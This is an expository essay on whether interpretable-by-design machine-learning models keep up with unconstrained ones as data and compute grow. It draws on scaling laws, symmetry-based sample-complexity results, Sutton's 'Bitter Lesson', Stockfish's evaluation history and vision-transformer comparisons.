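# Do models built to be interpretable keep up as data and compute grow?

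## What counts as transparent structure, and what it means to keep up

Machine-learning models differ in how much of their structure a designer fixes before training. A large neural network has a general-purpose layout and up to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it learns nearly everything specific to the task from examples. Other models have deliberate structure built in, such as a physical law, a symmetry, a short program, a sum of curves or a layer of named concepts. Designers impose such structure to make a model accurate when examples are scarce, or to let people read it. A common view, best known from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", is that the gain in accuracy fades as data and computing power grow. If so, anyone who wants a readable model may have to give up more accuracy as scale increases.

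Pneumonia offers a concrete pair of models. In the mid-1990s a multi-institution project set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Its most accurate models were neural networks. Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 recorded features for each, and fitted a generalized additive model. Such a model computes a risk score as a sum,

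score = f₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

where each f is a curve that a doctor can look at on a plot. The best version had 46 curves for single features and 10 heat maps for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, where AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler method in which every curve is a straight line, reached 0.843. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same split of patients, so the sum of curves and the black box came out roughly level.

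One of the curves showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would endanger them. The original team had found the same pattern in a set of readable rules and inferred that the network must have learned it too. They worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, so they chose logistic regression for use on patients. Caruana and colleagues point out that a doctor can delete the asthma term from the additive model or redraw it by hand.

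### Interpretable by design

The additive model is interpretable by design, meaning a person can see from its parts how it produces an output. The alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which someone trains a model without regard for readability and then explains what it does.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of black box models are usually second models that imitate the first. If the imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it misrepresents the original in the remaining 10% of cases. Even when their outputs agree closely, the two models may use different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict re-arrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in the simple model, and concluded that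 it mattered in COMPAS. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that post-hoc methods can succeed, but their success isn't guaranteed. Ordinary training rewards only prediction, so it does not push the network to form variables that are both meaningful to people and tied to the output. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a trained network's actual internal computation, aims for more faithful accounts than imitation does, but it also starts from whatever training happened to produce.

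*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing a part changes the output. The pneumonia curves pass this test because a doctor who redraws one changes the risk score.

Passing the test does not make a model easy to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates two standards. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning. The pneumonia model, with 56 terms, is plainly decomposable but only barely simulatable. Lipton adds that a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so we can infer little about transparency from a model's type alone.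 The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that inherent interpretability is "merely a claim that needs to be verified before it can be trusted". Interpretability also comes in degrees. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that recent neural network designs make the computation easier to analyse, but not fully or immediately understandable.

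### True structure and readable structure

Rudin's definition of an interpretable model combines two properties that are easily confused. She describes a model "constrained in model form" so that it either is useful to someone or obeys structural knowledge of the domain, such as a physical constraint. A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A structure is true of the problem when the correct answers satisfy it. For example, the energy of an isolated molecule stays the same however one turns the molecule, so building that symmetry into a model adds no false assumption. A structure is readable when it lets a person follow how the model reaches its output, so readability depends on the reader as well as the model.

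Whether a constraint is true directly affects a model's accuracy, because a false constraint prevents the model from expressing some right answers, however much data it has. A true constraint rules out only wrong answers. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives the example of the Standard Model of particle physics, which has the symmetries of relativity built in and could not describe a universe that lacked them.

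Their review similarly distinguishes a model's structure, which they call interpretability, from the mapping of that structure onto scientific knowledge, which they call explainability. They treat the two as correlated and hold that explainability always requires some interpretability, since one has to identify a part of a model before relating it to anything. That seems right about explaining, which needs a reader, but a model's structure can be true without one. For example, a network can respect a symmetry exactly even if nobody can follow the rest of its computation. Four examples show how far a model can have either readability or truth without the other.

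Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict the temperature along a metal rod. Training minimises both the misfit to measured temperatures and a penalty, called a physics-informed loss, that grows as the network's output departs from the heat equation. The equation is true of the rod, and anyone who knows the mathematics can read it, but it is in the training code, not the network. It therefore fails the test of Gao and colleagues, because deleting it after training changes none of the predictions. The trained network is an ordinary set of weights that obeys the equation only as closely as training reduced the penalty.

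Designers can build symmetry into the network itself. Gambhir and colleagues mention galaxy classifiers with built-in equivariance to rotation and reflection. Equivariance means that transforming the input transforms the output in a corresponding way. In a classifier, the label stays the same, since a spiral galaxy photographed upside down is still a spiral. The constraint is true because the sky has no preferred "up", and it holds by construction instead of by training. But users learn only this one fact about the model, and how it distinguishes a spiral from an elliptical galaxy remains as obscure as in any other deep network.

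In the standard design that Gao and colleagues describe, a model with a concept layer chains two functions, one from the input to a set of named concepts and one from the concepts to the answer. In a bird classifier the concepts might be wing colour and beak shape, and a user could see that the model mistook a brown wing for a red one and correct it. The design assumes little about birds except that the listed concepts are enough to determine the answer. Where that is false, the layer discards information the task needs and accuracy falls. Some later designs add a side channel, an unlabelled route around the concepts, which recovers accuracy but makes the model less readable.

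A short program may have both properties. Rudin reports that three if-then rules, using only age and number of past crimes, predict re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Anyone can run the rules by hand, but their cut-offs are not a law of human conduct. Newton's law of gravity is about as short, and it is very nearly true. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a case between these two, in which a program that searches for formulas examines gravitational data and returns Newton's potential with an extra term proportional to 1/r³. A physicist of Newton's time could read every symbol but would still have to decide whether the term was an artefact of the search, a reason to distrust the model, or a sign that Newtonian gravity was incomplete.

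Whether a model is true also depends on the problem it is meant to solve. The asthma curve correctly describes patients who receive intensive care, but it misleads a doctor deciding whether to provide that care.

### Four ways to keep up

Saying that a structured model keeps up requires choosing a baseline, either a less structured model or a standard method, and deciding what to hold equal in the comparison.

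The simplest comparison is to train both models on the same examples and measure their errors. This suits problems where examples are scarce, but it doesn't account for differences in human work or computation. A concept layer usually needs people to label the concepts, so the same thousand photographs require more human work. Language models with weight sparsity, in which training forces most connections to be exactly zero, currently need substantially more computation than ordinary ones, according to Barez and colleagues.

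Comparing models at equal computation, usually measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), shows that overhead. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues compared two DeepMind language models trained with about the same number of FLOPs. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, and its average of 67.5% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, was more than 7% better than Gopher's. Neither model is interpretable, but the comparison shows that the choice of what to hold equal matters, because Chinchilla did better at equal compute by training on more than four times the data.

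Equal training time is a third standard, and it can differ from equal FLOPs because hardware performs some operations faster than others. Hoffmann and colleagues gave their networks slightly fewer layers than earlier research recommended because the shallower networks ran faster on their machines. Structured models often do worse by this standard. Gao and colleagues note that Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which replace the single number on each connection with a learnable curve, often have significant computational overhead compared with standard networks.

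The last standard is performance on out-of-distribution cases, which differ in kind from the training data. Ordinary test sets do not measure this, since they come from the same source as the training set. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) notes that the pneumonia model was highly accurate on its test set but would have dramatically underestimated the danger to an asthmatic who had not yet received treatment. Deleting the asthma term would probably lower the test score a little, because asthma is correlated with survival in those records, but it would make the model safer for the kind of patient missing from its training data.

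Rudin objects to all such contests because they freeze the dataset. She worked on a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came when the team read the models, found errors in the data and in its own assumptions, corrected them and trained again. A comparison that ends after one round of training does not measure this benefit of a readable model. The data were messy and included free-text trouble tickets, and the team built the meaningful features of its most accurate models over these repeated rounds. It is less clear how far this applies to images, where, as Rudin acknowledges, deep learning brings major gains in performance and interpretability is much harder to define.

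### The scaling law, term by term

Each of these comparisons gives a result at one size. The view that structure falls behind is a claim about a trend, and researchers describe trends of this kind with a scaling law, a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, its training data or its training compute. The most popular form is the one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

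L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of error. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so higher probabilities mean a lower loss. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them to more than 400 runs. Their published values were off, partly because they rounded them and partly because their fitting program stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, discovered when they reconstructed 240 of the runs from a figure. The corrected law is

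L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

E, here 1.82, is the irreducible loss, which remains however much data and compute one adds, because text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 1.82 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about six equally likely tokens. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters can only approximate the ideal predictor. The third is the extra loss from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps.

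The exponents a and b set how fast the size and data terms shrink. Doubling the parameters cuts the size term by 21% at any model size, and doubling the tokens cuts the data term by 22%. The constant factors A and B raise or lower the terms without changing their rate of decline. Much of the argument about structured models depends on the difference between constant factors and exponents. A better constant factor gives a model the same proportional lead at every scale, while a better exponent gives it a lead that grows with scale. A model with a worse constant factor and a better exponent starts behind, catches up at a scale called the crossover, and leads beyond it.

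Training compute, C, is approximately 6ND. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the network makes a prediction, and computing the corrections to the parameters takes about twice as many operations. With this rule and the corrected constants, we can calculate the law's predictions for Gopher, Chinchilla, and a hypothetical model of Chinchilla's size restricted to Gopher's data.

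| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOPs (6ND) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Hypothetical | 70 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.132 | 2.031 |

The formula predicts a lower loss for the larger network at equal data (2.000 against 2.031), but for the smaller one at roughly equal compute (1.974 against 2.000). These are not measured losses, and they extrapolate well beyond the models used to fit the formula, which had up to about 16 billion parameters.

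For a fixed compute budget, the law also implies a best division between model size and data, about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this ratio held under three different ways of counting the original models' parameters, but it may not hold for other kinds of model. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to language models that refine a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best division for a given budget used 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data and a correspondingly smaller network. A fair comparison at equal compute therefore lets each kind of model have its own best division, since using the baseline's proportions for a structured model could make it look worse than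 it is.

The constants are uncertain, and this can greatly affect forecasts. Besiroglu and colleagues put the standard error of B at 1,293, more than half the estimate. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for alternative constants that matched the runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. More careful fitting narrows the range but does not always eliminate it. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible still disagreed by a factor of about 75. A predicted crossover between a readable model and its baseline, at a scale where nobody has trained either, is subject to this uncertainty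 in both curves.

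## How a built-in constraint can change a scaling curve

Suppose a free model, with no constraint beyond a general-purpose layout, has an error of 10·D^(−0.3) after training on D examples. These numbers are made up, though the exponent is not far from the 0.366 in the corrected Chinchilla law. A built-in constraint can improve the constant factor, improve the exponent, raise the floor below which error cannot fall, or add overhead without any gain.

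A constant-factor gain might bring the error down to 2·D^(−0.3), five times lower at every scale. To match it, the free model always needs about 214 times as much data, because 214^0.3 ≈ 5. If the constrained model has a thousand examples, the free model needs another 213,000, and if it has a billion, the free model needs another 213 billion.

If a constraint improves the exponent, the error might be 20·D^(−0.4). The constrained model then has a higher error than the free model on very small datasets, but with enough data it overtakes the free model and eventually any model that has only a better constant factor.

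A partly false constraint raises the error floor. With an error of 0.05 + 2·D^(−0.3), a model does almost as well as one with a true constraint while data are scarce. But even the best model that the constraint allows has an error of 0.05, so more data eventually stop helping.

Finally, a constraint may add nothing to what the model would learn anyway, while increasing the compute needed to process each example. If each example takes six times as much compute, the constrained model can process only D/6 examples with the compute the unconstrained model uses for D. Its error is then 10·(D/6)^(−0.3), or about 17·D^(−0.3), which is about 1.7 times the unconstrained model's error however much compute both models receive.

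| Error after training on D examples | D = 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free model | 1.26 | 0.158 | 0.0200 | 0.0025 |
| Constant-factor gain | 0.25 | 0.032 | 0.0040 | 0.0005 |
| Better exponent | 1.26 | 0.080 | 0.0050 | 0.0003 |
| Higher floor | 0.30 | 0.082 | 0.0540 | 0.0505 |
| Cost with no gain (at the free model's compute) | 2.15 | 0.271 | 0.0342 | 0.0043 |

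The sixfold increase in compute comes from *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025), which trained networks to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. One network was penalised whenever its predictions failed to turn with the molecule, which meant running five rotated copies of each molecule alongside the original. Its error fell with compute at the same rate as without the penalty, but was higher at any given amount of compute. For a given number of examples, the penalty reduced error slightly, so whether a constraint helps can depend on whether models are compared at equal data or equal compute.

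### Where two curves cross

Write the free model's error as F·D^(−f) and the constrained model's as S·D^(−s). The curves meet where the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by D^s and dividing by F gives D^(s−f) = S/F, so the crossover is at

D* = (S/F)^(1/(s−f))

For the better exponent above, S/F is 2 and s−f is 0.1, so D* = 2^10, or 1,024 examples. If the exponents are equal, the curves never cross. If one model has both the better exponent and the better constant factor, D* is less than one example and that model is better at every dataset size.

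The crossover depends on a power with the gap between the exponents in its denominator, so a small error in the gap moves the crossover a lot. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the crossover would move from about a thousand examples to about a million.

A floor needs a slightly different calculation. Setting 10·D^(−0.3) equal to 0.05 + 2·D^(−0.3) gives 8·D^(−0.3) = 0.05, so D^0.3 = 160 and D is about 22 million. For a floor E and a shared exponent f, the general formula is

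D* = ((F − S)/E)^(1/f)

Halving the floor to 0.025 postpones the crossover tenfold, to about 224 million examples. A model with a constraint that is very nearly true can therefore outperform a model without it on every dataset that anyone is likely to collect, even though the unconstrained model will overtake it given enough data.

### How much data a true constraint saves

Statisticians explain the effect of a constraint with bias and variance. If we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of D examples, variance is how much its predictions differ from one sample to the next, and bias is the gap between their average and the right answer. A constraint lowers variance because it leaves the model fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the sample. It adds no bias unless it is false, in which case it adds bias that no amount of data can remove.

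Whether a constraint still helps at scale depends on whether the amount of extra data it is worth grows with the dataset. More data also lowers the free model's variance, so the constraint's advantage can shrink. *Bias is the Absence of Data* (Yan, 2025) quotes the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever as saying that most methods whose benefit vanishes at scale are "extra training data in disguise". If a constraint is worth a fixed million examples, it lowers the free model's error by 19% when D is a million and by 0.03% when D is a billion, at which point little but its drawbacks remains. If it is worth a fixed multiple of D, the proportional gain never fades. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) gives an intuitive reason to expect the second pattern. Learning narrows down a set of candidate functions, and at every stage a model that respects a symmetry has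 a smaller set left.

For symmetries in simple models, mathematicians can calculate the saving. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, studied linear regression with d random inputs, n examples and noise of variance σ² in the answers. They fitted the usual least-squares model and then averaged it over all the transformations that leave the right answer unchanged. When n is greater than d + 1, the averaging lowers the expected test error by

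σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

where dim A is the number of independent ways of changing the weights that the symmetry rules out. If reordering the inputs never changes the answer, all d weights must be equal, so dim A is d − 1. If the only symmetry is that flipping the sign of one input changes nothing, that input's weight must be zero and dim A is 1. Both symmetries are true, but one is worth far more than the other.

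Suppose aיmodel has 100 inputs, the noise has variance 1, and the answer doesn't depend on the inputs' order. Building in this symmetry lowers the error by 0.99 with 201 examples, but by only 0.0099 with 10,101. The symmetric model has a hundredth of the free model's avoidable error at both sizes, which is a constant-factor gain. The free model's avoidable error is σ²·d/(n − d − 1), where σ² is the noise variance, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. It falls from 1 to 0.01, while the symmetric model's falls from 0.01 to 0.0001. Whether this matters in practice depends on the noise. With the unavoidable error of 1 added back, the total errors on the larger dataset are 1.01 and 1.0001, which most people would call a tie.

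Other results, for kernel methods, relate the saving to the number of transformations in the symmetry. Kernel methods make predictions based on how similar a new case is to the training examples, and very wide neural networks resemble them under some conditions. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021), the saving grows with the amount of data and can approach the number of transformations.

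Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extended the calculation to continuous symmetries such as rotation. The best achievable error is proportional to

(V/n)^(2r/(2r + d))

where r measures how smooth the target function is. V and d are the volume and dimension of the space of inputs once all versions of an input that the symmetry treats as the same have merged into one. A finite symmetry divides V by the number of transformations and leaves the exponent alone. For example, a picture 32 pixels on each side has 1,024 possible shifts, so each labelled picture counts as 1,024. With an exponent of 0.3, that would make the error eight times lower at every scale. A continuous symmetry can also lower d, which improves the exponent. A cloud of m points in space has 3m coordinates, and ignoring its position and orientation reduces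 the dimension to 3m − 6.

### What sets the exponent

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives an estimate of how much it helps to remove a few dimensions. In its argument, a model divides a d-dimensional space of inputs into small cubes and fits a flat surface within each one. Halving the width of the cubes takes 2^d times as many of them, but cuts the deviation from a smooth target by a factor of four and the squared error by sixteen. Squared error therefore falls as N^(−4/d), where N is the number of cubes, which stands for the number of parameters. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar argument for data, based on the distance from a new case to its nearest training example.

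In this account, d is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. An image with thousands of pixels may have a far smaller intrinsic dimension. On this view, a model's architecture affects the exponent only by changing d.

A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional set, so building rotational symmetry into the model lowers d from 60 to 57 and raises the exponent from 0.067 to 0.070, an increase of about 5%. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured much larger differences on molecules and concluded that symmetry probably does more than reduce dimension.

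The prediction of a small gain depends on the intrinsic dimension being close to the number of coordinates. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports a data exponent of 0.54 for a family of chemistry models, which implies a dimension of about 7.4. Removing three dimensions from such a problem would raise the exponent to 0.91. But testing the theory requires measuring the dimension separately rather than calculating it from the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan's measurements matched the theory well for networks learning from artificial targets. For GPT-type language models, the exponent implied a dimension of about 53, but the measured value was at least 90. Bahri and colleagues found the relationship less clear on standard image datasets.

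A constraint can remove many more dimensions if it breaks the problem into small parts. Sharma and Kaplan predicted, and confirmed in experiments, that when the right answer is a sum of separate functions, the function with the most dimensions sets the exponent. The pneumonia model is such a sum, and each of its terms uses at most two of the 46 features. However, Sharma and Kaplan's networks were unconstrained and learned the sum without having it built in. If an unconstrained network can do that, building in the sum makes the model readable but may not improve its exponent.

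Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, analysed a kernel method in which a built-in structure does change the exponent. Their target is a sum of functions that each depend on a small window of neighbouring inputs. The learner assumes windows of width w, and its error falls with exponent α/w, where α measures the target's smoothness. This exponent does not depend on the total number of inputs. With nine inputs and α = 1, the exponent is 1/3 for a learner with windows of three and 1/9 for one that treats all nine inputs together. To cut its error tenfold, the first learner needs a thousand times more data and the second needs a billion times more.

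Their model also produces two of the other outcomes. Requiring the learner to use the same function in every window divides the data it needs by the number of windows, a constant-factor gain. Making the windows narrower than the target's leaves an error that more data cannot remove.

The free model in that comparison could not learn the windows from data, because kernel methods cannot learn which inputs matter. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained deep networks, which can learn this, on sentences from artificial grammars in which each symbol expands into a group of smaller ones. Convolutional networks, which apply the same operation to every group of neighbouring symbols, improved faster with data than transformers, the standard design for language models. So the advantage can remain when the free model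 learns its own features, at least on data whose structure matches the convolutional design.

In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the design details of language models change the constant factors in scaling laws but not the exponents. They attribute the exponents to general mechanisms, including superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. Their formulas fit several families of language models well, but they present the idea as a hypothesis. If they are right, most interpretable designs can improve scaling by a constant factor at best. However, a design that keeps features apart to make them readable would alter one of these mechanisms, and their argument does not establish what the exponent would be in that case.

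Some problems may not have a meaningful scaling exponent. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) examines networks learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The task has no intrinsic dimension, yet the usual method of estimating one can still give a plausible number. The fitted exponent looks stable for a clock of one size but changes by 50% between sizes.

### What counts as low data

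A model is in the low-data regime when the available examples do not yet determine what the built-in structure would have supplied. How many examples it takes to leave that regime depends on the difficulty of the problem. A million examples can fill a two-dimensional space with a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, but in 60 dimensions, a grid with just two points along each dimension needs about 10^18 examples.

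The effect of a constraint also depends on which structure it builds in. Yan describes an example from optical flow, the task of working out how every pixel moves between two video frames. Real labels are very hard to obtain, so researchers train on artificial scenes such as warped pictures of chairs, and the leading networks have had two structures built in. One compares every patch of the first frame with every patch of the second, and the other refines an initial estimate in repeated steps. A newer system, WAFT, borrows large networks already trained on other images. It does well without the patch comparison because the borrowed training supplies what that comparison had provided, but its error nearly doubles without the repeated refinement, even when a direct prediction receives the same compute.

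A large dataset can still contain few examples of a rare condition. Suppose a hospital system has 100 million records and one patient in 100,000 has an unusual condition, which leaves 1,000 records of it. Across all patients, the free model in the invented example has an error of 0.040 and the model with the slightly false constraint has an error of 0.058, so the constrained model no longer has the lower error. If the models can learn about the rare patients only from those patients' own records, their errors for these patients are those for D = 1,000. The free model's error is then 1.26, about four times the constrained model's 0.30.

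That calculation is a worst case for the free model, which would normally learn something useful from other patients. It also assumes that the constraint holds as well for rare patients as for common ones, but asthma in the pneumonia data shows that a pattern can fail for an unusual group. Still, more data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Liu and Gore describe a mainstream account of scaling in which models learn frequent features first and rarer ones later, so some cases remain in the low-data regime at any size.

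### Why one comparison is not enough

At a million examples in the table, the model with the better exponent has an error of 0.080 and the one with the higher floor has 0.082. Both have about half the free model's error, and they would be hard to tell apart in an experiment of that size. At a billion examples, the model with the better exponent has a quarter of the free model's error, while the one with the higher floor has nearly three times the free model's error. Testing at a second, smaller size may not be enough to predict this difference. Between a thousand and a million examples, the curve with the higher floor falls as if it had an exponent of 0.19, so it looks like a model with a good constant factor and a poor exponent. Researchers need at least a third size to see the curve flatten, and a comparison at equal compute to see whether the constraint requires extra compute.

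The ranking of real architectures can change with scale. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten language model designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the standard transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher one at the largest (1.55 against 1.49). The standard transformer improved fastest with scale overall, although other designs beat it at particular sizes. None of these designs was built to be interpretable, but the ranking of an interpretable model tested at only one size could also change at another.

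Similar scores at large scale can also hide a real difference between models. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares how closely image networks match activity in the brain's visual areas. With little training, a network modelled on biology did well and general-purpose vision transformers lagged. With more training, the gaps narrowed and some transformers moved ahead. But the scores were also levelling off, and near a ceiling even a large proportional difference in the remaining error looks small. Researchers therefore have to estimate the ceiling and compare the remaining errors to tell whether an early advantage has disappeared or is just harder to see.

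## The bitter lesson, premise by premise

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation have eventually worked far better than methods that rely on human knowledge of a domain. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, which makes adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it improve more.

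Sutton concedes that researchers could in principle both build in human knowledge and rely on more computation. In practice, he writes, work on one takes time from the other, people become attached to the approach they chose, and hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He argues that building in knowledge always helps at first, but then progress levels off. The breakthrough, he says, eventually comes from scaling up search (trying out many possibilities) and learning.

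Sutton advises building in only methods for discovering structure, and leaving out simple ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. He is not entirely consistent, because the same essay approves of modern vision networks for using only convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is itself a built-in symmetry, since it applies the same operation at every position in an image.

The essay does not mention interpretability. As an argument against models that are interpretable by design, it would run as follows:

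1. The computation that researchers can use keeps growing.
2. General methods of learning and search turn more computation into better results.
3. Human knowledge built into a system gives an early gain that levels off and then obstructs progress.
4. The structure that makes a model readable is human knowledge of this kind.

If all of this is true, readable models fall behind as computation grows. Sutton supplies everything except the claim about readable structure.

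### Chess, Go and speech

In the 1970s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, while others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. These models needed much more computation. Sutton reports that the statistical methods won, and that deep learning later continued the trend with even less human knowledge and far more data. Rogers quotes the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek as saying that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist (*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, 2026).

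Go researchers put enormous effort into using human knowledge of the game to avoid search. Sutton judges that this work became irrelevant, or worse, once programs searched effectively at scale and learned by playing against themselves. One of those programs, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, trained on about 4.9 million games, according to *The FIL Hypothesis* (Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues, 2026).

The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. But the program used little learning, and people still wrote its rules for judging a position.

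Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, offers a cleaner test of those rules. It looks ahead through many sequences of moves and scores each resulting position. Experts used to write the scoring function by hand from chess concepts and tune it in test games, so this part of the program was interpretable by design. In 2020 the developers introduced a small neural network, trained on millions of positions, that computes the score from basic inputs. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports an immediate gain of more than 80 points of Elo, the standard scale of playing strength. A player with an 80-point lead scores about 61% of the available points against the weaker opponent.

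The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for five releases, hoping it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but it did neither. By 2023 it made up about a quarter of the code, and the program used it only when one side was far ahead in material. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, deleting it lowered the program's rating by about 2 Elo in each of three tests of 100,000 games. The two evaluations allow a nearly direct comparison of a readable component with a learned one. A passage from Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network, which corresponds to a score of about 19%.

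*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* nevertheless draws the opposite lesson from Stockfish. Its rival Leela started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing on an enormous scale, yet Stockfish beat it with a network hundreds of times smaller because its search was more efficient. This is good evidence against simply making networks bigger, but weaker evidence against Sutton, who counts search as a general method. Stockfish's networks also now learn from Leela's evaluations of over 100 billion positions, according to the 2026 release notes for Stockfish 18.

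That release also brought back some human knowledge by giving the network "threat inputs", which indicate the pieces under attack. The release as a whole gained up to 46 Elo. A concept that people chose can apparently still help at this scale, although the network learns for itself how much a threat is worth, and its score is no easier to interpret than before.

### Image recognition at equal compute

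For images, researchers have measured the crossover that Sutton describes. Each unit in a convolutional network takes input from only a small neighbourhood of the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others, so it has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, trained convolutional networks and transformers on datasets of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million images. The convolutional networks did better on the smallest dataset, and the transformers overtook them on the larger ones. On random subsets of the largest dataset, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute when both were trained on 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. On the full dataset, transformers matched the accuracy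 of convolutional networks with between a quarter and half of the compute.

The transformers learned much of the structure that wasn't built into them. They learned a code for each patch position, and nearby patches had more similar codes. Hand-designed two-dimensional codes brought no improvement. Adding a convolutional stage in front of the transformer helped slightly at small compute budgets, but the benefit disappeared in larger models.

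In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) suspected that the baselines were too weak. Many studies compared transformers with an older convolutional design, the ResNet, and the strongest transformers had also received far more compute. Smith and colleagues trained a newer convolutional family, the NFNets, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared them with published transformers trained on about 3 billion. All the models then had further training on ImageNet, a standard benchmark.

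| Model | Type | Pre-training compute (TPU-v4 core hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

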